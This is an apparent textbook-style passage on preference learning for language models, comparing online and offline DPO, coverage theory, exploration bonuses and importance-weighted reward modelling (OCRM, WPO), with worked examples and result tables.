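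In the length example, M is a single number, and each label comparing a 50-word response with a 100-word response adds about 0.043 to it. Suppose w is 2.5 and a rater unexpectedly prefers the shorter response. With s = 1, that label lowers w by about 0.8 if 10 labels came before it, but by only 0.009 if 1,000 did.

With 4,096 features, M would have about 17 million entries, and computing its exact inverse would be too slow for large models. The practical version therefore uses an iterative approximation and replaces part of the accumulated information with a damping term that grows during training. In tests with 6,400 labels selected from an existing dataset, it took about 30% as long as standard training:

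| Source of the features | Method | Accuracy on test pairs | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Standard training | 69.8% | 4,982 seconds |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | One-pass update | 70.4% | 1,489 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Standard training | 67.3% | 4,701 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | One-pass update | 67.1% | 1,325 seconds |

The differences in accuracy are about as large as the variation between runs. The tests measured how well the reward model learned from existing pairs, not whether it stayed accurate while a policy trained against it.

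The guarantee also assumes that one set of weights is correct for every response, which Ackermann and colleagues reject in their inconsistency argument. If this assumption fails, the one-pass update has the same weakness as pooling all the labels, because M preserves the influence of the old ones. After 1,000 labels on responses of 50 and 100 words, a reward model fitted to the pooled data would need about 1,550 labels on responses of 250 and 300 words before it stopped favouring length. A model fitted only to the new labels would need far fewer to learn that raters prefer the 250-word response.

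## Why preference labels on the policy's own responses help it improve

Collecting labels on the policy's own responses has two benefits, which experiments often combine. First, the policy trains on fresh responses, which helps even if a fixed reward model scores them. Second, labelling those responses lets developers correct the reward model on the kinds of text the policy now writes. Only new outside labels add information about what raters prefer.

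### How fresh labels limit the reward model's error

Let e be the error in the reward model's score for a response, leaving out any constant that applies to every response to the same prompt. Let w be the importance weight, here the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the model that wrote the labelled responses. The average of |e| over the policy's responses equals the average of w · |e| over the labelled responses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares, so

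average |e| on the policy's responses ≤ √(average of w²) · √(average of e²)

Both averages on the right are taken over the labelled responses. The first factor is the root mean squared importance weight, and the second is the reward model's error on the kind of data it was trained on. The first factor equals 1 if the current policy generated the labelled responses, because w is then 1 for all of them. Otherwise it is larger, since the weights always average 1 and the average of their squares is 1 plus their variance.

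Suppose that 1% of the SFT model's responses are long, compared with half of the current policy's. The weight is 50 for long responses and about 0.5 for the rest, so the first factor is about 5. If the reward model overrates every long response by 2 points and makes no other mistakes, its root mean squared error on the SFT model's responses is 0.2. Its average error on the policy's responses is 1, almost exactly the limit. Preference labels measure the gap between two scores. For that gap, the weights of the two responses multiply, so the factor is about 25.

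Half of the current policy's responses are long, so if they were labeled, this mistake would dominate the training loss. Fitting would then correct it, provided the reward model is flexible enough and has enough labels. The benefit is temporary. If later training makes each token of a 300-token response 1% more probable, the whole response becomes about 20 times as probable, and the weights are far from 1 again.

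The inequality is a worst-case bound, so a reward model that generalises well can still be accurate on responses raters have never seen, whatever the weights are.

### The advantage of fresh responses without new labels

The inequality doesn't explain why online training helps when the reward model is fixed. Tang and colleagues posed this as a puzzle. Their preference model cannot contain more information about raters than its training labels do, yet training the policy on the model's preferences between fresh responses works better than training it on those labels directly.

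Both methods used the same loss, IPO (Identity Preference Optimization), to make the comparison fair. IPO resembles DPO, but it penalises the squared difference between a pair's margin and a fixed target, so training stops pushing the two responses apart once the margin reaches the target. The four datasets covered summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers. A gold preference model with 11 billion parameters labelled the pairs. The policy and the learned preference model each had 770 million parameters.

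Tang and colleagues compared online and offline methods at the same KL divergence from the SFT model, measuring quality by win rate against a strong policy trained directly on the gold model's judgements. They tried several learning rates, penalties and training lengths for the offline method but only one configuration for the online method. The online method still generally did better at the same KL divergence, and its lead in peak quality was largest on summarisation and helpfulness.

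They then tested five possible explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers a wider range of responses | Save all the pairs from an online run, shuffle them, and train offline on them | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The offline responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs from the finished online policy, with gold labels | Slightly better than the SFT model, with a low win rate |
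| The preference model judges pairs better than the offline policy does | Compare their accuracy, then check whether a policy's accuracy predicts its win rate | The preference model is more accurate, but a policy's accuracy does not predict its win rate |
| Losses that contrast two responses are at fault | Fine-tune on the better response in each pair and ignore the other | The gap remains, except on Chatbot Arena |
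| The policy is too small | Use policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrows slowly but does not close |

The shuffling test isolates the effect of when the policy sees each pair, because offline training on the saved pairs in their original order repeats the online run exactly. A little shuffling did not reduce quality, but heavier shuffling clearly did. Responses therefore need to be roughly, but not perfectly, on-policy.

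The range of responses still matters in some settings. When the policy was fine-tuned only on the better response in each pair, the shuffled pairs worked about as well as online training. With larger policies, they also closed much of the gap on two of the three tasks. Developers would still have to complete an online run to obtain the shuffled pairs, so this method does not let them avoid online training.

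A policy can rank responses more accurately than another and still write worse ones. Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the pairs in the original dataset correctly, while online policies ranked fewer than half correctly but wrote better responses. Offline training lowered the probability of both responses in a pair, as often happens in DPO, and this can improve the ranking without making good responses more likely. An online policy that starts to favour some other poor response will soon sample it, and the preference model can then rate it lower.

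The finished online policy's responses were better but also further from what the SFT model writes, so the test that used them changed two things at once. In a further test, offline training worked better if at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model. A large difference in quality between the two responses was not enough. Tang and colleagues conclude that offline data helps most when it is close to what the policy writes at the start of training. They did not test the strongest models available at the time, so the gap between online and offline training may differ for those.

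### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) makes the puzzle harder by proving that online and offline training produce the same policy if the policy and the reward model can represent exactly the same reward functions and training always finds the best solution. This holds however many labels there are and whichever responses they cover.

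In practice, the two methods produced different policies when Pythia models were trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. The reward model started from the same SFT model as the policy and learned from the same labels. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 responses to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best and worst for a DPO step. After the same number of steps, online DPO had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO, with GPT-4o as the judge. A round of online DPO also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, without any new outside labels.

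Their explanation builds on the same idea as D2PO, that judging a response is often easier to learn than writing one. In their example of a maze, a model can judge a route by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce a route it has to know which way to turn at every point. A limited set of labels may therefore be enough to train a model to judge responses well but not to write them well. Online training then searches only for policies whose responses the learned judge scores highly, and ignores the many other policies that fit the labels. DPO cannot narrow the search this way because its implicit reward comes from the policy's own token probabilities, so it has to learn to write good responses in order to judge them.

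Two results fit this explanation. A separate reward model ranked held-out pairs more accurately than DPO's implicit reward, although both were trained on the same labels. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as one the policy's size, which suggests that judging these summaries is fairly simple.

Swamy and colleagues also tested two tasks on which judging should be no easier than writing. When the task was to write two-word summaries, online DPO's advantage shrank to about one point at most. In the second task, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written reference. A judge that knows the reference could copy it out, so writing is no harder than judging. Online DPO gave no improvement on this task. The policy had not reached its limit, because another pass of offline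 DPO raised the score slightly.

These tests support the explanation but don't rule out others. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so the old labels may already have covered most of the useful two-word summaries. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model was not given the reference summary and may have been too inaccurate to help. The explanation also predicts that the gap disappears with unlimited labels, but the gap stayed roughly constant across the dataset sizes tested. The paper suggests that even the full dataset was far too small for the gap to close.

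There was less support for the idea that extra fresh responses simply make training easier. Adding prompts to nearly triple the training data barely improved online DPO.

A fixed reward model still limits how much the policy can improve from fresh responses. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the preference model's accuracy fell as the online policy moved away from the original responses.

### Why offline training needs broader coverage

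Another explanation concerns responses missing from the labelled pairs. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) measures coverage by C, the largest ratio of a response's probability under a policy to its probability under the SFT model that wrote the labelled responses. Global coverage means that this ratio is at most C for every possible policy, so the SFT model must give every possible response a probability of at least 1/C. Language models give almost any text some probability, but it can be so small that C is extremely large.

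DPO and IPO provably need global coverage to guarantee a good policy. The proof uses an example with three possible responses, one of which the SFT model never writes. Suppose it writes each of the other two half the time, and the preference labels compare only those two. After DPO training, the policy might write each of them 45% of the time and the unseen response 10% of the time. The two labelled responses are still equally likely, so the DPO loss has not changed. At β = 0.1, their implicit rewards have changed by only about 0.01. But the policy's KL divergence from the SFT model is now infinite, and so is the KL penalty in the objective that DPO is meant to optimise.

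Online RL measures the KL penalty on the policy's own responses, so it would penalise the policy for writing the third response. If the reward model's scores always lie between −R and R, the trained policy's KL divergence is at most 2R/β. Coverage then matters only for policies within that distance, which is called local coverage. Song and colleagues prove that the shortfall from the best policy is at most of order

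C · √(average squared error of the reward model on the SFT model's responses)

The proof resembles the Cauchy-Schwarz argument above but uses the largest weight instead of the root mean square. The guarantee is useful only if C is moderate, which a KL limit alone does not ensure. With scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the KL limit is 20, but the best policy under the reward model could make a response up to 485 million times as probable as before.

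Song and colleagues tested whether the penalty matters in practice by training offline DPO with an added KL penalty on fresh responses. These responses need no labels or scores, so any improvement comes from the penalty alone. In Reddit summarisation with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. PPO still had a higher win rate in earlier experiments with a similar set-up. In Swamy and colleagues' comparison, the gap remained even though both methods used the same DPO penalty. Better control of unseen responses therefore explains only part of the advantage of online training.

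### How coverage improves from round to round

Song and colleagues analyse a fixed set of labels. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* instead studies iterative DPO with outside labels on each new batch. It uses a related definition of C, based on how much response features vary under the best policy compared with the policy that generates the pairs. A high C means the labelled pairs contain little information about features that matter for the best policy.

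Let d be the distance between the current policy's parameters and the best policy's, and n the number of labels in a batch. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the guarantee for one round is

(next d)² ≤ C(d) / n

C(d) is the worst coverage of any policy within distance d of the best policy. If the first batch is large enough, the new policy is closer to the best one, so C(d) is smaller. This makes the next batch of the same size more informative, which brings the policy closer again. An offline learner keeps the starting policy's coverage no matter how many labels it collects.

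The difference in the number of labels can be large. To get within a distance ε of the best policy, offline learning needs on the order of C/ε² labels in the worst case, where C is the starting coverage. The headline figure for on-policy learning is C · ln(1/ε). With C = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants, these come to:

- **Offline:** 1,000 / 0.0001 = 10 million labels.
- **On-policy:** 1,000 × ln(100) = about 4,600 labels.

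The full result for on-policy learning also requires at least R²/ε² labels, where R now stands for the largest distance the theory allows between the starting policy and the best one. Because C cannot exceed e^(2R), a coverage of 1,000 means that R is at least 3.45. The requirement is therefore at least about 120,000 labels, far more than 4,600. This limits the saving in this example to about 80-fold, compared with 2,000-fold under the headline formula.

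The theory depends on several assumptions:

- Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry rule, and the outside source labels pairs exactly according to the true preferences. If the source is biased, the policy converges to the source's preferences instead.
- The policy is a simple model that adjusts the SFT model's log probabilities by a weighted sum of fixed features, and some choice of weights gives the best policy.
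- The best policy's responses vary enough in every feature for labels to reveal its weight.
- Coverage worsens in a regular way as the policy gets further from the best one.
- The true rewards stay within a moderate range.
- The first batch contains at least about C labels, with further factors for the number of features and the required confidence.

A large language model does not satisfy the assumption about fixed features, and nobody can measure its C directly. The offline figure also comes from a starting policy chosen to be unfavourable, so an ordinary dataset may do better. The paper's theory also includes an alternative to fresh sampling, a method that writes half of each batch in advance, choosing responses that together reveal as much as possible about the features. This method needs only two rounds and avoids the dependence on C.

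The experimental results are consistent with the direction of the theory. Using Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, the paper compared five rounds of on-policy DPO with five passes over the first round's pairs. The on-policy version kept improving, while the offline version stopped improving early and got worse after its first pass. For chat with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 reached 45.4% after three on-policy rounds and 41.3% after three passes of offline training. However, on-policy DPO in the summarisation test received new labels in every round, five times as many in total, so the experiment doesn't test the prediction that on-policy learning needs fewer labels. A fixed reward model supplied all the labels, which made them easy to obtain. For settings where outside labels are scarce, the reductions in labelling measured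 by Singhal and colleagues and by Asghari and colleagues are more direct evidence.

### When responses from other models work better

Pairs written by other models sometimes improve a policy more than its own responses do. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, ran two rounds of DPO, using either the policy's own responses or responses that a mixture of other models had written for the UltraFeedback dataset. PairRM labelled both kinds, so the difference in results did not come from using different labellers. The table shows the change in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percentage points.

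| Policy at the start of the round | Other models' responses | Own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr-7B SFT model | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Phi-2 | +0.2 | −1.6 |
| Zephyr-7B, after a round on other models' responses | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, after a round on its own responses | +8.5 | +5.5 |

Sun and colleagues propose that training has two stages. The policy first needs varied responses to learn what raters prefer, and later needs good ones. To test this, they trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better but less varied than the UltraFeedback pairs. Training on the Llama pairs raised the SFT model's win rate by only 5.4 points, but it raised the win rate of a policy already trained on the UltraFeedback pairs by 8.6 points.

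They also propose a test for choosing between the policy's responses and those from the other source. A preference model compares the two, and developers train on whichever wins more often. The test picked the better source in most cases, but it failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. It also suggests a simpler explanation of the results, that a weak policy's preferred responses are too poor to learn much from. This fits the findings of Pan and colleagues.

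Results with responses from a much stronger model fit this account. *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had received little training beyond its initial fine-tuning. Pairs of responses from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct improved it much more than pairs of its own did. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had been trained more thoroughly, improved more with their own responses.

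Wang and colleagues also combined the two sources by having the stronger model write the first few tokens of a response and the policy write the rest. They tested openings of two to eight tokens to find the best length. The mixed responses scored higher under the reward model than the policy's own, while staying close to what the policy would normally write. DPO on these responses did better than DPO on either source alone.

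The benefit may also depend on the task. In *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025), training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the policy's own responses gave a higher win rate than training it on UltraFeedback's responses in mathematics (by 5.7 points) and coding (7.0), but a lower one in creative writing (2.9) and personal recommendations (3.3). Each category contains only part of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, so the smaller differences may be noise. The pattern would fit the exception that Tang and colleagues found for Chatbot Arena, where users ask many open-ended questions.

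In Li and Khashabi's comparison, an equal mixture of the policy's own responses and other models' responses gave the best overall results. On UltraFeedback prompts with the Tulu-3-8B SFT model, the win rate was 20.6% with the mixture, 15.2% with the policy's own responses and 14.2% with the other models' responses, all with the same number of pairs. They sampled all the policy's responses from the SFT model before training, so the comparison does not cover a policy that keeps generating new ones.

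All three studies used a fixed labeller for both sources of responses, and none updated a separate reward model. They therefore provide evidence about which responses to train the policy on, but little about which responses raters should label to keep a reward model accurate. A developer could first fine-tune a weak policy on a stronger model's responses, then collect outside labels on the policy's own responses once those are good enough to compare.

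### Responses that the policy never writes

If raters label only the policy's own responses, they may never see a better kind of response that the policy rarely writes. If one in a million of the policy's responses is of this kind, a set of 64,000 pairs has only about a 12% chance of including at least one. When the set includes none, training gives no signal to make such responses more common, unless the reward model or the policy generalises from other responses. The importance weights can all be 1 for the current policy and still be enormous for a better policy that often writes such responses.

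Improving coverage does not solve this problem. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* cites earlier proofs that, in the worst case, any learner starting from the SFT model, online or offline, needs about C samples before it can learn the best policy. The proofs use a starting policy that almost never samples the best response. Faster learning begins only after the first useful examples appear. Asghari and colleagues choose the pair on which an ensemble disagrees most, but this does not help either if none of the policy's 16 responses is of the missing kind.

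Exploration bonuses try to make the policy look for such responses. They rest on a principle called optimism, which treats an uncertain option as if it were as good as the evidence allows. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, analyse three methods of this kind: VPO, XPO (Exploratory Preference Optimization) and SELM. In each round, VPO chooses the reward function that maximises

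fit to the labels + α · (highest objective that any policy could reach under this reward function)

Preference labels reveal only differences between rewards, so the method measures the objective relative to a comparison policy. With the bonus, a response that raters have rarely seen can receive a high score, because few labels contradict that score. The policy then generates the response more often. If raters dislike it, the new labels lower its score, and if they like it, the policy has improved. The coefficient α sets the weight of the bonus relative to fitting the labels.

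The bonus works only if the labelled pairs reduce the uncertainty that the bonus rewards. VPO draws both responses from the current policy. Li and Yan describe a case with one good response and two equally bad ones, in which the comparison policy mostly writes the good response. Until raters see the good response, VPO has no labels showing how the bad ones compare with it, so the bonus favours both bad ones. The policy then keeps writing them, and raters compare them with each other. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, there is at least a 16% chance that the policy stays well below the best policy for about 11,000 rounds.

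XPO and SELM, as Li and Yan describe them, compare a response from the current policy with one from the SFT model. This avoids the problem in that example but can make it hard to tell which of the policy's responses is better. Suppose the SFT model's response has a reward of 0 and two new responses have rewards of 10 and 8. Raters would prefer the first new response to the SFT model's 99.995% of the time and the second 99.97% of the time, so those labels would barely help distinguish the two new responses. If raters compared the new responses directly, they would choose the better one 88% of the time.

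Li and Yan propose comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy, and measuring the bonus relative to the latest policy. This keeps the comparison informative as both policies improve. They prove that the total loss from writing worse responses during learning no longer grows exponentially with the range of rewards divided by β. Their proof treats every response as a separate option, and the bound grows with at least the square of the number of options. A language model can write so many different responses that the bound is not useful without an assumption about how labels on one response inform the score of another.

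## Reweighting old labels to fit the current policy

Exploration bonuses help only if raters keep labelling the responses the policy generates. When no new labels are available, developers can refit the reward model to the old ones, giving more weight to the response pairs that the current policy is likely to generate. Ackermann and colleagues propose this method, which they call off-policy corrected reward modelling (OCRM), to remedy the inconsistency they found in ordinary RLHF.

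### The weighted loss

Suppose the SFT model, π_old, wrote all the labelled responses, and the policy is now π. The chance that a particular labelled pair appears in the dataset is a product of four probabilities: that of the prompt, that of each response under π_old, and that of a rater preferring y_w to y_l. If π had written the pair, only the two response probabilities would be different. Dividing the new product by the old one cancels everything else and leaves the pair's weight:

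v = (π(y_w | x) / π_old(y_w | x)) · (π(y_l | x) / π_old(y_l | x))

weighted loss = −v · log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

On average, the weighted loss on the old pairs equals the ordinary loss on pairs from the current policy. The label probability is unknown, but it cancels because a rater's preference between two given texts does not depend on which model wrote them. The raters must also apply the same standard throughout, because v does not correct for changes in how they would judge the same two texts.

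Computing v requires no new responses. Developers run each old response through both models and add up the log probabilities of its tokens under each. The weight is always defined because a language model gives every text a nonzero probability, so the denominator is never zero. But the dataset contains only responses the SFT model wrote, and reweighting cannot add missing ones.

### The length example with weights

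In the original length example, raters compared only short responses. Reweighting would give all those pairs the same weight, so the reward model's slope would stay at 2.5 however far the policy had moved. Now suppose the dataset has 1,000 pairs, of which 980 compare a 50-word response with a 100-word one and 20 compare a 250-word response with a 300-word one. The current policy would produce 20% short pairs and 80% long ones.

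| Pairs | Number | Share of old data | Share under current policy | Weight of each pair | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 980 | 98% | 20% | 0.204 | 200 |
| Long | 20 | 2% | 80% | 40 | 800 |

Raters prefer the longer response in 78% of the short pairs and 32% of the long ones. Weighting the pairs lowers the longer response's overall win rate from 77% to 41% and the fitted slope from 2.40 to −0.71, the best value for the current policy's pairs. The reward model now gives shorter responses higher scores, without any new labels.

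The corrected slope depends almost entirely on 20 labels. A standard measure of this problem is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size here is 1,000² / 32,041, or about 31, so the 1,000 reweighted labels are roughly as informative about the current policy's pairs as 31 fresh ones. Reweighting changes how much each old label counts but adds no information. On average, raters would prefer the longer response in 6.4 of the 20 long pairs. There is a 16% chance that they would prefer it in nine or more, in which case the weighted fit would still reward length. With 1,000 fresh labels, the chance of this mistake would be negligible.

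Weights also matter less when the reward model can fit all the labels at once, because it doesn't have to choose which ones to get right. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) discusses evidence that weights have little effect on models large enough to fit their training data almost perfectly, at least with the usual cross-entropy loss, which includes the Bradley-Terry loss. A reward model that makes one pass through inconsistent human labels is unlikely to fit them that well, but a large one may come closer than a straight line does.

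### How this differs from PPO's ratio

PPO also divides new probabilities by old ones, but it uses the ratio to correct the policy update and leaves the reward model's scores unchanged. If the reward model overrates long answers, PPO will train the policy towards them even when every ratio is exact.

The documentation of verl, a software library for reinforcement learning on language models, lists other mismatches that such ratios can correct. For example, responses may come from an old checkpoint or from generation software that computes slightly different probabilities from the same parameters. These corrections apply to the policy update, whereas OCRM changes the reward model.

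### Weighting the DPO loss

*WPO* (Weighted Preference Optimization; Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead weights each pair in the DPO loss. If we sampled pairs from the current policy and kept only those that already have a label in the dataset, each labelled pair would appear in proportion to π(y_w | x) · π(y_l | x), so WPO uses this product as the weight.

WPO's weight has no denominator, unlike OCRM's. Suppose response A has a probability of 10⁻²⁰ under both the SFT model and the current policy, while response B has risen from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻²⁵. OCRM's ratio makes B count 100,000 times as much as A, to make up for the old data containing too few responses like B, whereas WPO's formula makes A count 100,000 times as much as B. Ackermann and colleagues note that WPO's weight is a correct adjustment only if the model that generated the data gave every response the same probability. They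 consider it a reasonable choice when that model's probabilities are unknown, as they were for Zhou and colleagues, whose dataset, UltraFeedback, includes responses from GPT-4.

In practice, Zhou and colleagues replace each response's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, because the product of those probabilities is tiny and varies enormously between responses. They also adjust for how confident the policy is at each token, so that its own responses get weights of about 1. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 20.6% for DPO, 22.0% for WPO without the confidence adjustment and 24.4% with it. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the win rate was 28.2% for DPO and 33.8% for full WPO. The DPO and full WPO figures are averages over five runs.

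Weighting each pair by its rejected response alone worked about as well as full WPO, while weighting by the preferred response alone usually did worse than plain DPO. One possible reason is that lowering the probability of a response achieves little if the policy would almost never write it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that WPO still does worse than training on fresh responses.

Later papers have applied the full ratio to other losses. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, use it in DPO and similar methods to weight old pairs so that they approximate pairs sampled from the current policy. They report less over-optimisation than with other forms of regularisation. Lodkaew and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift*, weight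 DPO for conditions after release, when both prompts and preferences may differ from those in the training data. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) multiplies the token ratios in the same way to weight examples for supervised fine-tuning. None of these methods corrects a separate reward model, whereas OCRM retrains one.

### How large weights increase the error

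Ackermann and colleagues prove a limit on the error of a reward model fitted with weights. Let N be the number of labelled pairs, W the largest possible weight and C the largest possible loss on one pair. With probability at least 1 − δ,

excess loss on the current policy's pairs ≤ 4W · R + W · C · √(2 · log(2/δ) / N)

The excess is relative to the best reward model of the same form. R is the Rademacher complexity, which indicates how well reward models of that form could fit random labels on N pairs. Both terms approach zero as N grows, provided the reward model's parameters stay within a fixed range. Weighted fitting is therefore consistent, unlike ordinary fitting on the SFT model's responses.

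The second term grows with W, so when W doubles, developers need four times as many labels to keep the term constant. In the length example, W is 40, and with C = 1 and δ = 0.05 the second term is 3.4. This is too large to be a useful guarantee, because a reward model that rates every pair 50–50 has a loss of only 0.69. With the 278,496 pairs in Ackermann and colleagues' language model experiments, the term would be 0.21.

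Real weights can be far larger than 40. If each token in two 106-token responses becomes 5% more probable, the pair's weight is about 31,000, and a few such pairs would dominate the fit.

The bound also covers only one reward model, fitted for one version of the policy. As Ackermann and colleagues note, it doesn't guarantee that alternating between training the reward model and training the policy leads to the best policy.

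### The stages of OCRM

Strictly, the weights go out of date with every policy update. Refitting the reward model that often would be too expensive, so OCRM works in stages:

1. Developers fit the first reward model to the old labels without weights.
2. The policy trains against the reward model with PPO, for 100,000 responses in the main experiments.
3. Developers compute the weights for the current policy and retrain the reward model on the same labels.
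4. They move the reference for the KL penalty from the earlier policy to the current one, since the new reward model should be most accurate there.
5. They reset PPO's value function and the optimiser's running averages, which reflect the old rewards, and return to the second step.

Shorter stages gave worse results. The value function is inaccurate for roughly the first 20,000 responses after each reset, which may be the reason.

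Weighting works well in the small simulation where the policy picks points in a square. Ackermann and colleagues used the exact weights and retrained the reward model after every 200,000 samples. After three stages the policy was close to the best possible, while PPO with the original reward model had stopped improving. But the starting policy's points covered most of the square, so the old data already included the areas the policy moved into. A language model's old responses cover a much smaller part of what it could write.

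### Flattened and relative weights

For language models, Ackermann and colleagues tamed the weights in two ways. Flattening raises each weight to a power η between 0 and 1, which brings it closer to 1. Relative weighting divides by a mixture of the old and new probabilities instead of by the old probability alone. With 90% of the mixture from the old model, no weight can exceed 10. They used both, with η = 0.001:

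final weight = (v / (0.9 + 0.1 · v))^0.001

The effect is drastic, as these values calculated from the formula show:

| Log of v | Raw weight v | After flattening | With relative weighting as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| −10 | 0.00005 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 1.010 | 1.002 |
| 100 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 1.105 | 1.002 |

The largest possible weight is 10^0.001, or 1.0023. A pair that the current policy is 22,000 times as likely to write as the SFT model therefore counts only 0.2% more than a pair whose probability hasn't changed. Pairs that the policy has become less likely to write lose more weight, but even at a log-ratio of −100 they keep nine tenths of it. If half the pairs had the lowest weight in the last column and half had the highest, the effective sample size would still be 99.7% of the number of pairs.

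This stops a few pairs from dominating the fit, but it also removes nearly all of the correction. In the length example, the final weights would lower the slope of 2.40 by less than 0.001, instead of moving it to −0.71. The proof of consistency also no longer applies, because it requires weights that reproduce the current policy's distribution.

Ackermann and colleagues suggest, as a guideline, that η = 0.001 roughly gives the geometric mean of the token ratios in their chatbot experiments, where responses are 106 tokens long. But a geometric mean over 106 tokens needs an exponent of 1/106, or about 0.0094, which is about nine times as large.

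### Results on summarisation and chat

The language model experiments used an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model to label the pairs and evaluate the final policies. The table gives the percentage of responses that this model scored above the dataset's reference response.

| Task and policy | SFT | DPO | WPO | PPO | OCRM, two stages | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 43.7 | 47.0 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
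| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 76.1 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 64.8 | 64.5 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B (GRPO in place of PPO) | 27.5 | 70.3 | 71.5 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 12.4 | 10.9 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 39.3 | 67.6 | 64.5 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

Three-stage OCRM beat PPO or GRPO in every row, by 9 to 28 points on summaries and about 3 points on chat. It also beat RLP, a baseline that retrains the reward model without outside labels, wherever both were tested. Only the first row averages several runs. It uses three, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for three-stage OCRM. The chat results could therefore be due to chance.

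Much of the 28-point gain with Pythia 2.8B probably comes from a weak baseline, since PPO did much worse than DPO with that model. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune PPO's KL penalty for the 2.8B model, although tuning it helped with Pythia 1B.

WPO did better than DPO in three rows and worse in three, although Ackermann and colleagues describe its improvement as consistent. The responses in their experiments came from the SFT model, so DPO started with data much closer to the policy than in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

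In another test, GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold reward model. The win rate on summaries was 30.1% for the SFT model, 57.0% for PPO, 62.9% for two stages of OCRM and 70.4% for three, so the gain doesn't depend on one particular gold model. But GPT-4.1 nano both labelled the training data and judged the summaries, so this test too measures how well the policy learned one labeller's preferences.

In a single Pythia 1B run, a fourth stage raised the gold win rate from 71.7% to 74.4% and a fifth raised it to 74.9%, which suggests that the method was approaching its limit. Responses were slightly less varied after three stages than under PPO. Among 20 responses to the same chat prompt, the average number with distinct meanings fell from 11.9 to 11.3.

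### How much of the gain comes from the weights

OCRM changes several things at once: the weights, the repeated fitting of the reward model, the KL reference and the value function. Ackermann and colleagues tested some of these separately, with one run each of Pythia 1B on summaries:

| Version | Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Fixed | 59.6% |
| PPO with resets of the value function and optimiser | Fixed | 60.0% |
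| PPO with a moving KL reference | Fixed | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two stages | Retrained once with weights | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three stages | Retrained twice with weights | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference accounts for 7.9 points of the 12.1-point gap between PPO and the full method. The weights could explain at most part of the remaining 4.2 points, which is not much larger than the variation between runs.

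Even that part may have another cause, because no run retrained the reward model without weights. Each new fit makes somewhat different errors, so a policy that has learned to exploit one reward model may be unable to exploit the next in the same way. Bai and colleagues' reward models, fitted to separate halves of the labels, disagreed in this way after a policy had trained against one of them. OCRM refits to the same labels, so the effect would probably be smaller. A run with every weight set to 1 would show how much refitting alone contributes.

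Varying the strength of the weights also suggests that the correction isn't driving the gain. In two-stage runs without relative weighting, the win rates were 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2% for exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03, compared with 64.4% for PPO. An exponent of 0.03 is large enough to cut the influence of a pair with a log-ratio of −100 to 5%, yet raising the exponent thirtyfold made no consistent difference to the win rate.

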